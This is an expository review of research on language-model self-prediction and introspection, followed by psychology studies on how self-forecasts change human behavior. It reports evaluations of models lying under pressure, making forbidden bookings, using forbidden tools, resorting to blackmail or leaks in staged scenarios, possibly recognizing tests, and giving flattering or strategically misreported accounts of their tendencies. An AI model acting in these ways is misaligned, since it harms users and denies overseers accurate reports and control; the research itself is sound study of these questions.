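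The rule does for the program roughly what Levi wanted for people, since both bills remain serious possibilities while it decides. But the trouble came from how the program reasons about actions it won't take, as well as from its certainty. Hieronymi's bride or groom can be certain of marrying and still know roughly what would happen if they called off the wedding. The program has only "if" statements that are true by default when it doesn't take the action they describe, however absurd the stated consequence. If it had a better way to work out what would happen, it might be able to predict itself safely.

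Deliberate contrariness is also dangerous if an agent's proof system is flawed. If a robot with this rule wrongly proved that it would not step off a roof, it would step off.

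## How well language models predict their next answer

The impossibility proofs don't rule out agents that predict themselves correctly nearly all the time. Only experiments can show how often real agents are right, and in the simplest ones a language model predicts a single response of its own. The forecast and the answer come from separate conversations, so the forecast can't affect the answer. The remaining possible causes of a wrong forecast are too little computing power, missing information and bias.

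### A baseline and an outsider

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as what the second character would be, whether the answer would start with a vowel, or whether it would be the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out the answer first.

The percentage of correct forecasts means little without a baseline. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a forecaster that always says "even" will be right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of a forecaster that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. A score no higher than this baseline is not evidence that the model can predict its individual answers.

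Beating the baseline doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge. Almost any capable model can predict that its answer to "9 × 4" would have 6 as its second digit, because it can calculate that the answer is 36. To test for privileged access, researchers use cross-prediction, in which a second model tries to predict the first model's behavior. Both models must train on the same examples of that behavior, since otherwise the second might do worse only because it lacked them. If the first model still predicts itself better, it seems to be using information that the examples don't contain.

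### Results for GPT-4o and Llama

Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts, such as unfinished Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries. They then tested it on six other sets, including lists of animals and exam questions. GPT-4o forecast correctly 32.6% of the time before training, about as good as the baseline, and 49.4% afterwards. Some of this improvement may have come from learning to give usable replies. Untrained models gave no usable reply to about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong.

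The cross-prediction results avoid this problem because both forecasters had training. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, managed 31.8% on the same task. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Greater skill at the task can't explain why each model did better on itself. More examples didn't close the gap either. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. (The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself less than one percentage point better than an outsider did.)

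Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-forecasts change when its behavior does. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no self-prediction questions included. Suppose GPT-4o used to continue the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with Somalia and now continues it with China. If it is asked to forecast the second character of its continuation, "h" matches its new behavior and "o" matches its old behavior. On prompts where the behavior had changed, the forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

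If the model had been reciting memorized facts about itself, its forecasts should have matched its old behavior more often. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it would change with the state it describes. These forecasts pass a similar test because they changed when the model's behavior did. They were still wrong almost two-thirds of the time, and models given more than 1,000 of the new answers began to lose the ability to predict themselves.

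### Forecasting the spread of answers

At higher temperatures, a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers "cat" 60% of the time when asked for an animal, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of its answers and "e" in 30%. If an experimenter repeatedly asks what the second letter of its answer would be, a perfectly calibrated model will answer "a" 70% of the time. The model never states this probability, so the experimenter has to infer it from how often the model gives each letter.

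Binder and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap between the forecast and actual probabilities. When Llama predicted the second letter of an animal's name, the gap fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 after. An outside model trained on the same examples had a gap of 21.3 points.

This is perhaps the most surprising result in the study, because the training examples contained only the answer given at temperature 0 and no information about how often "bear" came second to "cat". However, the animal task was a favorable case. Llama had a clear advantage when predicting the second character or the first word of its answers, but not when predicting which of several options it would pick or whether its choice would fit an ethical description.

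### Simulating an answer in one pass

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single trip through a stack of layers. Given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and a question about the second character of its answer, the model might compute "Fuji" in the earlier layers, extract the "u" in the later ones, and output only "u". If the earlier layers also hold weaker candidates such as "Everest", this would explain how a model can predict the spread of its answers as well as the most likely one.

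A simulation like this can take little computation, because a one-word answer may need only one forward pass. A hundred-word film review needs over a hundred passes, each of which depends on the words chosen so far. A model that must give its forecast immediately can't do all that computation in a single pass.

If this account is right, the forecasts should fail for long answers, and they did. Models could not beat the baseline when forecasting whether a film review they would write would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long their response would be. Even the trained GPT-4o could not beat the baseline when predicting the third word of its answer. These failures fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because long answers may be hard for any forecaster to predict. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check for the two steps.

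The advantage also disappeared for a more practical question, whether a model will abandon its answer when a user responds "Are you sure?" Models often do, even if the answer was right. Llama learned to predict whether it would abandon its answer with 74.5% accuracy, well above the baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. To simulate its behavior, Llama would have to work through its first answer, the user's challenge and its second answer, which may be too much for one pass. Another model can learn from examples which questions tend to make Llama change its answer.

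### Self-knowledge or resemblance

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for results like Llama's. A model's reports might match its own behavior best because it resembles itself more than any other model does, even if it has no special access to itself. Similarly, someone asked what people usually eat for breakfast may think of their own breakfast, and would predict their identical twin's about as well as their own. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two systems are very different.

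To test this, Song and colleagues needed models that were almost twins. Their 21 open models included versions of one model, OLMo, that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. None received any training in self-prediction. The researchers made two measurements for pairs of sentences like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps":

1. They computed the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, to see which it would be more likely to produce.
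2. They asked the model a question such as which sentence was better English, and recorded how strongly it favored one answer.

Song and colleagues then compared each model's reports with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its reports should match them better than they match its twin's. Reports did match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words that have no correct continuation.

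These results limit what we can conclude from Binder and colleagues' experiments without overturning them. Models without special training did poorly in those experiments too, so both studies can be right about such models. The two studies also asked different questions. A model asked which sentence is better English can reasonably judge the English without considering which sentence it would be more likely to write. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's reports and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although both methods gave mostly correct answers.

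If two models behave almost identically, each can predict the other by working out its own answer. Song and colleagues' comparison is therefore a good test for knowledge that only the model itself could have, but it can't rule out that a model predicts itself by simulating itself. Training a model that behaves almost identically to Llama to predict Llama would be a useful further test. If that model also scored about 48.5%, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would come from the predictor's resemblance to Llama.

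*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides some evidence for both views. Researchers trained models to describe a target model's inner workings and the effects of changing its input. The target explained itself better than other models did, even more capable ones. But how well a model explained a target's inner features also depended on how similar the two models were.

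### Whether simulation is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder and colleagues' models had some privileged access, but deny that this is enough for introspection in a strong sense, which they define as a second process that monitors the first. A model that labels a restaurant review "positive" also gets the label from its own internal states, and this isn't considered introspection. A model that computes "Fuji" and reports its second letter, "u", may likewise be doing ordinary processing on a slightly longer task. They also argue that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for that one task, so success after training doesn't show that models generally have the ability.

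Singh and colleagues studied models' reports about their internal states, but one of their experiments is also relevant to self-prediction. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's internal states and found that the model could learn to predict the labels from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input text alone, and these did equally well. Experiments on self-prediction should likewise test whether a predictor without access to the model's internal states does as well as the model itself. Cross-prediction does this, because the outside predictor is given the prompt and the training examples but not the target's internal states.

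For self-prediction, the accuracy of the process and the range of answers it can predict matter more than whether it counts as introspection. A model that predicts its answer by rehearsing it is still predicting its own behavior, and the prediction can be correct. But if models predict their answers only by rehearsing them, accurate predictions of one-word answers are no reason to expect accurate predictions of long ones.

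### Avoiding one's own answer

A model may be able to anticipate its answer without being good at describing it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this with the Second Chance Game, in which a model has to act on its expectation but never states it. The model first answers a set of difficult questions. Later it sees one of them again, with its earlier answer removed and a message, sometimes false, that the answer was wrong. It must now give a different answer, so it has to work out what it said before.

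Models often change their answers after small changes in wording, so Ackerman needed a baseline here as well. In a neutral version of the game, he told the model that its earlier response was lost in transmission and asked it to choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game. Telling the model it was wrong raised the rate by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, for a score of 0.5. Many models scored above zero without fine-tuning, but the best made only about half the changes they should have.

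A model could also score above zero without anticipating its answer. Ackerman checked for three strategies that would allow this, using multiple-choice questions and models whose token probabilities were available. If a model picked at random, it would do no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong. If it deliberately picked implausible options, it would not favor the option that had been its second choice. If it added noise to its decisions, its probabilities would be more spread out than before. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised scores that none of the three strategies could explain on both sets of questions.

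The checks don't show whether these models avoided their own earlier answers or merely the answers that most models would give. In that respect, the game is weaker evidence of privileged access than cross-prediction. It may also understate what models can anticipate. A model should find it easiest to avoid an answer it was sure to give, but the models changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain. Ackerman suggests that they simulate themselves differently from people. They may also simply have trouble giving up a strong favorite, especially if it was correct and the message was false. In that case, they know what they would have said but fail to act on it. (Ackerman's other game, in which a model may pass a question to a teammate, tests whether models know when they are likely to be right, which matters for planning.)

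### Forecasting a choice before thinking it through

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) divides self-prediction by how far ahead the model has to look. It treats a model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next word for any text so far. Short-term policy introspection is forecasting properties of the next few words, while long-term policy introspection is forecasting something that emerges only over a long output, such as a conclusion reached after pages of reasoning. The taxonomy also includes inverse policy introspection, in which a model infers which prompt produced one of its outputs. This may draw on the same knowledge as forecasting.

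They built a benchmark with tasks of all three types. In the short-term task, a model must predict which word will appear at a given position in its response, from the first to the tenth. Across the benchmark, models without special training predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). However, the other models hadn't studied the behavior they were predicting, and the comparison doesn't control for similarity between models, so Song and colleagues' objection applies in full.

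In the long-term task, a model faces an ethical dilemma with two options. Naphade and colleagues let it reason in writing ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They also asked it to forecast its eventual choice without reasoning first. For this task's control, they separately asked it to answer the dilemma immediately. The forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning, so it was not just forecasting its gut answer.

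A model can't simulate long written reasoning in one forward pass, so it must have used some shortcut. Perhaps most of the dilemmas had a feature that reliably decided the outcome. Or asking for a forecast may make the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues looked inside a different model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a forecast made one late layer draw on a wider range of words in the dilemma. Copying this pattern into a run where the model gave its gut answer produced about 24% of the difference between the gut answer and the forecast. They conjecture that the wider pattern leads to a broader analysis, as written reasoning would. If so, the model is like the guest at Liu and Price's bed and breakfast, who answers a question about what they will order by deciding what to order.

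### Newer models and edited prompts

Recent studies have moved from letters and words to the more practical question of whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on several such tasks and scored each by how far it beat a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome. Such a rule can account for most of a raw score. For example, a model that changes its answer after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting "no change".

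The models did somewhat better than the simple rules but made some elementary mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem and predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. When Zeng and colleagues added the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini did so in all 10. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming exercise would use at least one of the built-in functions on a list, but only 1 of its 5 attempts did. Five attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely, but if 92% had been right, a count that low would occur only about once in 5,000 times.

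These cases show that strong models can misjudge even short answers, but not how often this happens, because Zeng and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate failures. More capable models did not always score better. When models forecast whether an edit would change their answer, some smaller ones beat the simple rule by more than several stronger ones did.

Training helps here too, but it seems to teach general patterns more than self-knowledge. After training, one of Alibaba's Qwen models could predict how Llama would react to an edit better than Llama could. But self-prediction had an advantage when another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, forecast how likely an edit was to change the answer.

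Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for edits that explain mistakes in realistic conversations. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs had the names "max" and "min", which were misleading. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to forecast the effects of such edits, each on its own behavior and on the other's. In both cases, the outsider did as well as the model predicting itself. (When models forecast how often they do something across many situations, Blandfort and Pawar find no privileged access either.)

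Models may reveal more about themselves when they can write at length. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers gave a predictor a model's explanation of its own answer and asked it to forecast that model's other answers. These explanations improved the forecasts more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger models. But those other models were unlike the one being predicted, which could account for some of the difference.

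Anyone who can run the model again can avoid most of these difficulties. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided if the prompt had been different. The researchers solved this by letting a model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. This simulation runs outside the model and can use as many forward passes as the answer needs. It requires a full extra run, or many runs for a reliable forecast if the answers vary.

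## How well language models predict their general tendencies

A model can sometimes predict its own one-word answer by simulating it, but a single simulation can't show how often it behaves a certain way. If a model abandons 30% of its correct history answers when a user disagrees, it would have to simulate many such exchanges and count the results to find that rate by this method.

The model could also have learned the figure as a fact about itself, as some people know they are usually late. But ordinary training gives it little chance to do so. The training text contains plenty about how AI assistants behave but almost nothing about how this one will behave after training. Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own habits. A model asked about its tendencies might therefore describe a typical AI assistant instead.

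### Nine kinds of behavior

Blandfort and Pawar tested this possibility with nine evaluations. Five measure how often a model

- answers exam questions correctly,
- gives up correct answers under pushback,
- picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points,
- lies under pressure, or
- treats applicants differently by age, sex or race.

Two of the tests use a simulated airline agent and record how often it makes bookings or changes that company policy forbids and how often it hands the customer to a human. The last two measure how often a model uses a forbidden tool under pressure, and how often it resorts to blackmail, leaks or worse in staged workplace scenarios. The study covers nine models but counts them as twelve, because three ran both with and without written reasoning.

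Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the exam subjects. A forecaster predicts a rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The correlation is +1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measurements, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. A forecaster that gives the same number for every condition scores 0. The overall level doesn't affect the correlation, so predictions that are 20 points too low in every condition can still score +1.

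Even a perfect forecaster would usually score a correlation below +1, because the measured rates are uncertain. If a model's true rate is 30%, a measurement from 20 trials will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the best attainable correlation, which they call the noise ceiling. They excluded cases where noise outweighed the real differences between conditions, and they wrote down their main claims before scoring the final test data.

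| Information | Subject of the question | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same rates, given to a separate model | The model being tested | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
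| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |

The +0.04 is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a short description leaves out details that affect behavior. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and ran each model on them. Each model's behavior in the new scenarios correlated only +0.14 with its behavior in the original tests, so someone who had watched the model in similar situations would also have predicted its behavior poorly.

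Showing the model the exact items largely removes this problem, at least for short exchanges. The model forecasts each item separately, and the average of those forecasts is its predicted rate. The correlation is still only +0.24, and in the median case it reaches 27% of the noise ceiling.

### Whether the answers are about the model

If the +0.24 came from self-knowledge, models should do worse when the question is about "capable AI agents in general". They did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error. One might object that the items still address the model as "you", so it may imagine its own response even when the question is about other agents. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the surrounding text in the third person and again found no advantage for questions about the model itself. (The test items themselves had to stay the same.)

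The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, with correlations of +0.35 and +0.24. This comparison slightly favors the average, because averaging cancels some of the errors in individual answers. Taken one model at a time, the answers had an average correlation of +0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and +0.25 with the behavior of other models.

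The separate model that read the measured rates, Claude Sonnet 4, may have been better at using such records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar gave six models one another's records. Models averaged +0.24 when reading their own record and +0.25 when reading another model's. A record of past behavior helps, but it doesn't seem to help the model it describes more than it helps other models.

A model might know its tendencies and decline to state them. Survey researchers have a method for this, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing lists with and without the sensitive item reveals how common it is, and nobody has to admit to it. With this method, the models' answers had a correlation of zero with their behavior. That makes simple reluctance an unlikely explanation, although Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from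 strategic misreporting. (Questions about the model itself also shifted its answers in a flattering direction.)

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. To measure this, Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model from the average measured behavior of the others. If that prediction has correlation r and the noise ceiling is c, then

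1 − (r/c)²

estimates the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model. For exam accuracy the share is only about 4%, because most models find the same subjects hard. For the airline agent's forbidden changes it is about 97%, but the final test had only seven conditions there and the models saw only the start of each conversation.

The demographic evaluation is a better test because it has 33 conditions and a model-specific share of about 76%. The models' forecasts from the exact items added a little to what other models' behavior already predicted, both in that evaluation and across all the evaluations, where the added correlation averaged +0.12. This gain may come from self-knowledge or from reading the items in ways that the comparison models' behavior doesn't capture. The results are therefore consistent with some self-knowledge, but not much.

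The forbidden-tool evaluation shows how a generic answer can be right by luck. Given only a description, every model predicted that it would almost never use the forbidden tool. This was correct for GPT-5.5, which never used it in the final test. But the models that did use the tool used it about 42% of the time on average.

### Larger models

The study included three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them fairly with the smaller models, their self-reports from a description scored only 0.02 higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports, but the trend was not statistically significant. When given the exact items, the frontier models scored +0.36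 and the smaller ones +0.32, and their answers about AI agents in general were just as good.

Frontier models are also hard to study this way because some of them almost never misbehave in these tests. If a model's rate is zero in every condition, there is no pattern to predict, and Blandfort and Pawar have to exclude it. They can't tell whether such a model would behave equally well outside a test or had recognized that it was being tested. Other limits they list are that all nine evaluations are public, that the models used little or no written reasoning, and that the estimates of what is specific to a model depend on which models it is compared with.

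### Nine questions about a prompt

A model can also have a tendency on a single prompt, since repeated runs may give different answers. Zeng and colleagues built their benchmark of nine question types around such tendencies, using prompts about school arithmetic, programming, harmful requests and social bias.

| Question to the model | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| Would this edit change your usual answer? | Yes or no |
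| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Probability |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Probability |
| How confident did you say you were when you answered this? | Probability |
| How often will your output have a certain feature? | Probability |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice |
| Which of three parts of the prompt affects your answer most? | Choice |
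| What will your full output be? | Text |
| What edit would change your answer? | Text |

Skill is a model's score minus the score of a simple rule, which scores zero on the two text questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at +0.147.

Zeng and colleagues compare this with a maximum of +1, which makes the models look worse than they are. On probability questions, the score is 1 minus the squared error. Always giving the average rate scores at least 0.75, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so a perfect forecaster can beat that rule by at most 0.25. The maximum gain is 0.5 on yes/no questions and about 0.67 on choices among three options. Averaged over the nine question types, the highest possible skill is a little over 0.5. The best model achieved somewhat more than a quarter of that.

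Some of the wrong predictions look like descriptions of a typical assistant. In the arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged, the figures imply that Alex weighs 498 pounds, but a misleading note gives Alex's recorded weight as 497. Both models predicted they would trust the calculation, but when they solved the problem, they noticed the conflict and usually went with the note. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason and was right, because it changed its answer in only 3 of 10 runs.

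Opus made a similar mistake when it overestimated how often its code would use certain built-in functions. It had explained that max() was the usual way to solve the problem. That may be true of programmers in general, but Opus usually wrote out the comparison instead.

In another case, Opus had to say which part of a prompt most affected its answer to a puzzle. It picked an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. But it had ignored that instruction in all five original answers, and removing the instruction changed none of them. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five, mostly from 1 to 60. Opus seems to have judged how important the instruction looked, without considering that it would not follow it.

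### What reinforcement learning improved

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model a higher reward the closer its forecast of its own behavior came to its measured behavior. The training questions came from roughly 100 datasets, none of which were used in the benchmark.

Training on a mixture of question types raised the average skill of all three models. It also worked for Qwen3 models of three sizes. Training on one type of question often improved performance on others, though unevenly. A model trained instead to imitate correct answers did badly on types of question it wasn't trained on.

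In a harder task, a model predicts how an edit early in a long conversation will affect its later behavior. Training on this task alone improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the original benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse. These results suggest that models can be trained to predict how prompts will affect their behavior, whether or not they do so through privileged access.

### Two tests of privileged access

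Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models have privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues found none. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Each question described an edit and asked whether it would change how often some behavior occurred. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. Each forecaster was trained on 23,944 examples.

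The forecasters did learn from their training, so failed training doesn't explain the result. All four approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that read the same conversations without training on the target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two small models, on the narrower question of whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Another possibility is that a model has to learn the target's general habits before it can use any private information, which would take more examples when the questions are more varied.

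*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations instead of forecasts. If a model has judged whether one patient has heart disease, for example, a predictor forecasts its judgment of a similar patient, with and without the model's explanation. The researchers report the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

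For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which removed 35.6% of the errors. Across the 18 models in the study, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

A model's own explanation removed more of the predictors' errors than an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how briefly the employee had worked there, while Claude's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's education and length of service, all five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

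They take this as evidence that a model has information about itself that no outside observer could have. But each of the other models was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and had no record of how the target behaved elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues gave their outsider thousands of examples of the target's behavior, from which it may have learned what a model's own explanation would have revealed. Both results could then be correct, because a model's explanation can contain specific information about that model that an outsider could also learn by observation.

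Researchers could give another model many examples of the target's judgments and ask it to explain the latest one. If the target's own explanation still helped predictors more than the other model's did, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

The advantage is also small. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong about 28% of the time, so removing another 4.3% of those errors adds roughly one correct forecast in every hundred. Most of the benefit came from having an explanation at all, whichever model wrote it. For the GPT-5 family, other models' explanations removed 31.7% of the errors, and the models' own explanations removed 35.9%.

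Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong forecast. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

### Better forecasts of single answers, but not of habits

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training a model to predict its individual answers also improves its predictions of its habits, as it should if the two are the same ability. They repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 examples in which a model predicts a feature of its next response, and then measured both abilities in four models.

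| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Correlation of self-reported tendencies with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.2% for Llama, so it went from barely beating this baseline to beating it by 30 points. Its self-reports about tendencies hardly changed. (These correlations come from the data used to choose the prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with the +0.04 average in the main results.)

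Blandfort and Pawar suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to report something it already computes while preparing an answer. The model doesn't compute how often it behaves a certain way across situations, so fine-tuning can only teach it that rate as a separate fact. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't examine the models' internal computations.

Llama's forecasts from the exact items also improved little, from +0.45 to +0.50. This is more surprising because each of those forecasts is about a single item. It may be partly because many items involve more than one short reply, which is hard to simulate in one pass. Blandfort and Pawar propose having the model write out its response to each item before forecasting. Better forecasts would suggest that the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

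The researchers also trained models directly on the models' own measured rates. The models became better at predicting similar rates but did not improve broadly across the other evaluations, and the training changed the behavior they were learning to predict.

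## How making or learning a self-forecast changes behavior

A forecast of an agent's behavior can change that behavior in several ways. The agent may state the forecast and still have it in mind, or in the conversation, when it acts. It may learn the forecast through training that also alters its behavior. Or it may read what other people expect it to do. The response functions in earlier examples, such as f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, were invented, but psychologists have been measuring how stated forecasts affect people since 1980.

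### Errors that erase themselves

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments. In the best known, he asked some students to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Almost half said they would. When the request came later, 31% of the students who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) gives the rates for all three experiments.

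| Request | Agreed, without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed, after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect money for charity | 4% | 48% | 31% |
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the national anthem over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |

Predicting made students more likely to do the charity work and less likely to write the essay or sing. In each case, the predictions were far from the behavior of students who had not made predictions, but much closer to the predictors' own behavior. Sherman called these prediction errors "self-erasing".

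The formula f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q gives a rough measure of the influence. In the charity experiment, q is 4%, the average forecast is 48% and the result is 31%, so α is about 0.6. It is about 0.9 in the essay experiment and slightly above 1 for singing, probably by chance, since only 52 students took part in the singing experiment.

These experiments show only part of the response function. Each student chose their own forecast, so we don't know what those who predicted they would help the charity would have done if they had predicted they wouldn't. Finding out would require assigning forecasts at random, but people can't sincerely make a forecast that someone else chose for them.

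### Predicting one's own vote

Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tested the method in the 1984 US presidential election. The evening before the election, callers asked 32 registered students at Ohio State University whether they expected to vote, and all 32 said yes. Another 28 students got the same call without that question. Turnout was 87% among the students who were asked and 62% among the others, excluding four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere.

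The sample was tiny, and the result is not statistically significant under a common correction for small samples. A companion experiment on registering to vote found a difference of roughly ten points, which could easily have been chance. The callers also asked students who said yes for their most important reason, so giving a reason might have mattered more than making the forecast.

*Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* (Gerber, Orlich and Smith, 2003) repeated the voting study with a larger group that better represented American voters. According to the research center J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, interviewers phoned voters in a New England town before the 2000 presidential primary. They randomly assigned voters to be asked whether they expected to vote, what reason they had for voting, both or neither. None of these questions changed turnout,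 whether people had voted often or rarely in the past.

A much larger experiment found at most a small effect. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, randomly assigned 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania to receive no call or one of three calls before the 2008 primary. The first call only encouraged people to vote. The second also asked whether they intended to. The third added three questions to help them plan: what time they would go to the polls, where they would be coming from and what they expected to be doing beforehand.

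Callers reached only about a quarter of the people they were supposed to phone. Among those reached, the question about intentions raised turnout by an estimated 2.0 percentage points (standard error 1.5), so the true effect could be zero. The call with the planning questions raised it by an estimated 4.1 points (standard error 1.7), which is statistically significant. However, the difference between the two estimates is too small to show that planning works better than predicting.

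The planning call seemed to help only people who were the sole eligible voter in their household, raising their turnout by 9.1 points. Nickerson and Rogers had not expected this. They suggest that people who live with other voters have often made a plan already. Consistent with this, people in one-voter households answered "don't know" to the planning questions more often. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

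Some forecasts have little effect because people already have firm habits. Before a 1987 primary in Seattle, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) asked registered voters whether they would vote. Of those who rarely voted, 75% said yes, but few of them voted. Making the prediction raised turnout significantly only among people with a moderate voting record.

### The effect shrinks

Researchers now call this the question-behavior effect, a term that also covers questions about intentions, attitudes and past behavior. An early review by Spangenberg and Greenwald combined 11 studies and found a small to medium effect. In one study, 51% of students who had predicted whether they would cheat on a take-home quiz did not cheat, compared with 29% of those who had not made a prediction. In another, health club members who had stopped coming made about twice as many visits over six months if someone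 had asked them to predict whether they would go.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found that asking these questions had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something anyway, an effect of this size raises the share to about 60%. Small studies with large effects were overrepresented, which suggests that studies finding no effect often went unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.15, which would raise the share in the same example by about six or seven percentage points.

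The average was also higher for students (0.31) than for other people (0.12), and higher in laboratories (0.38) than elsewhere (0.17). For risky or undesirable behavior, such as using illegal drugs, there was no clear effect.

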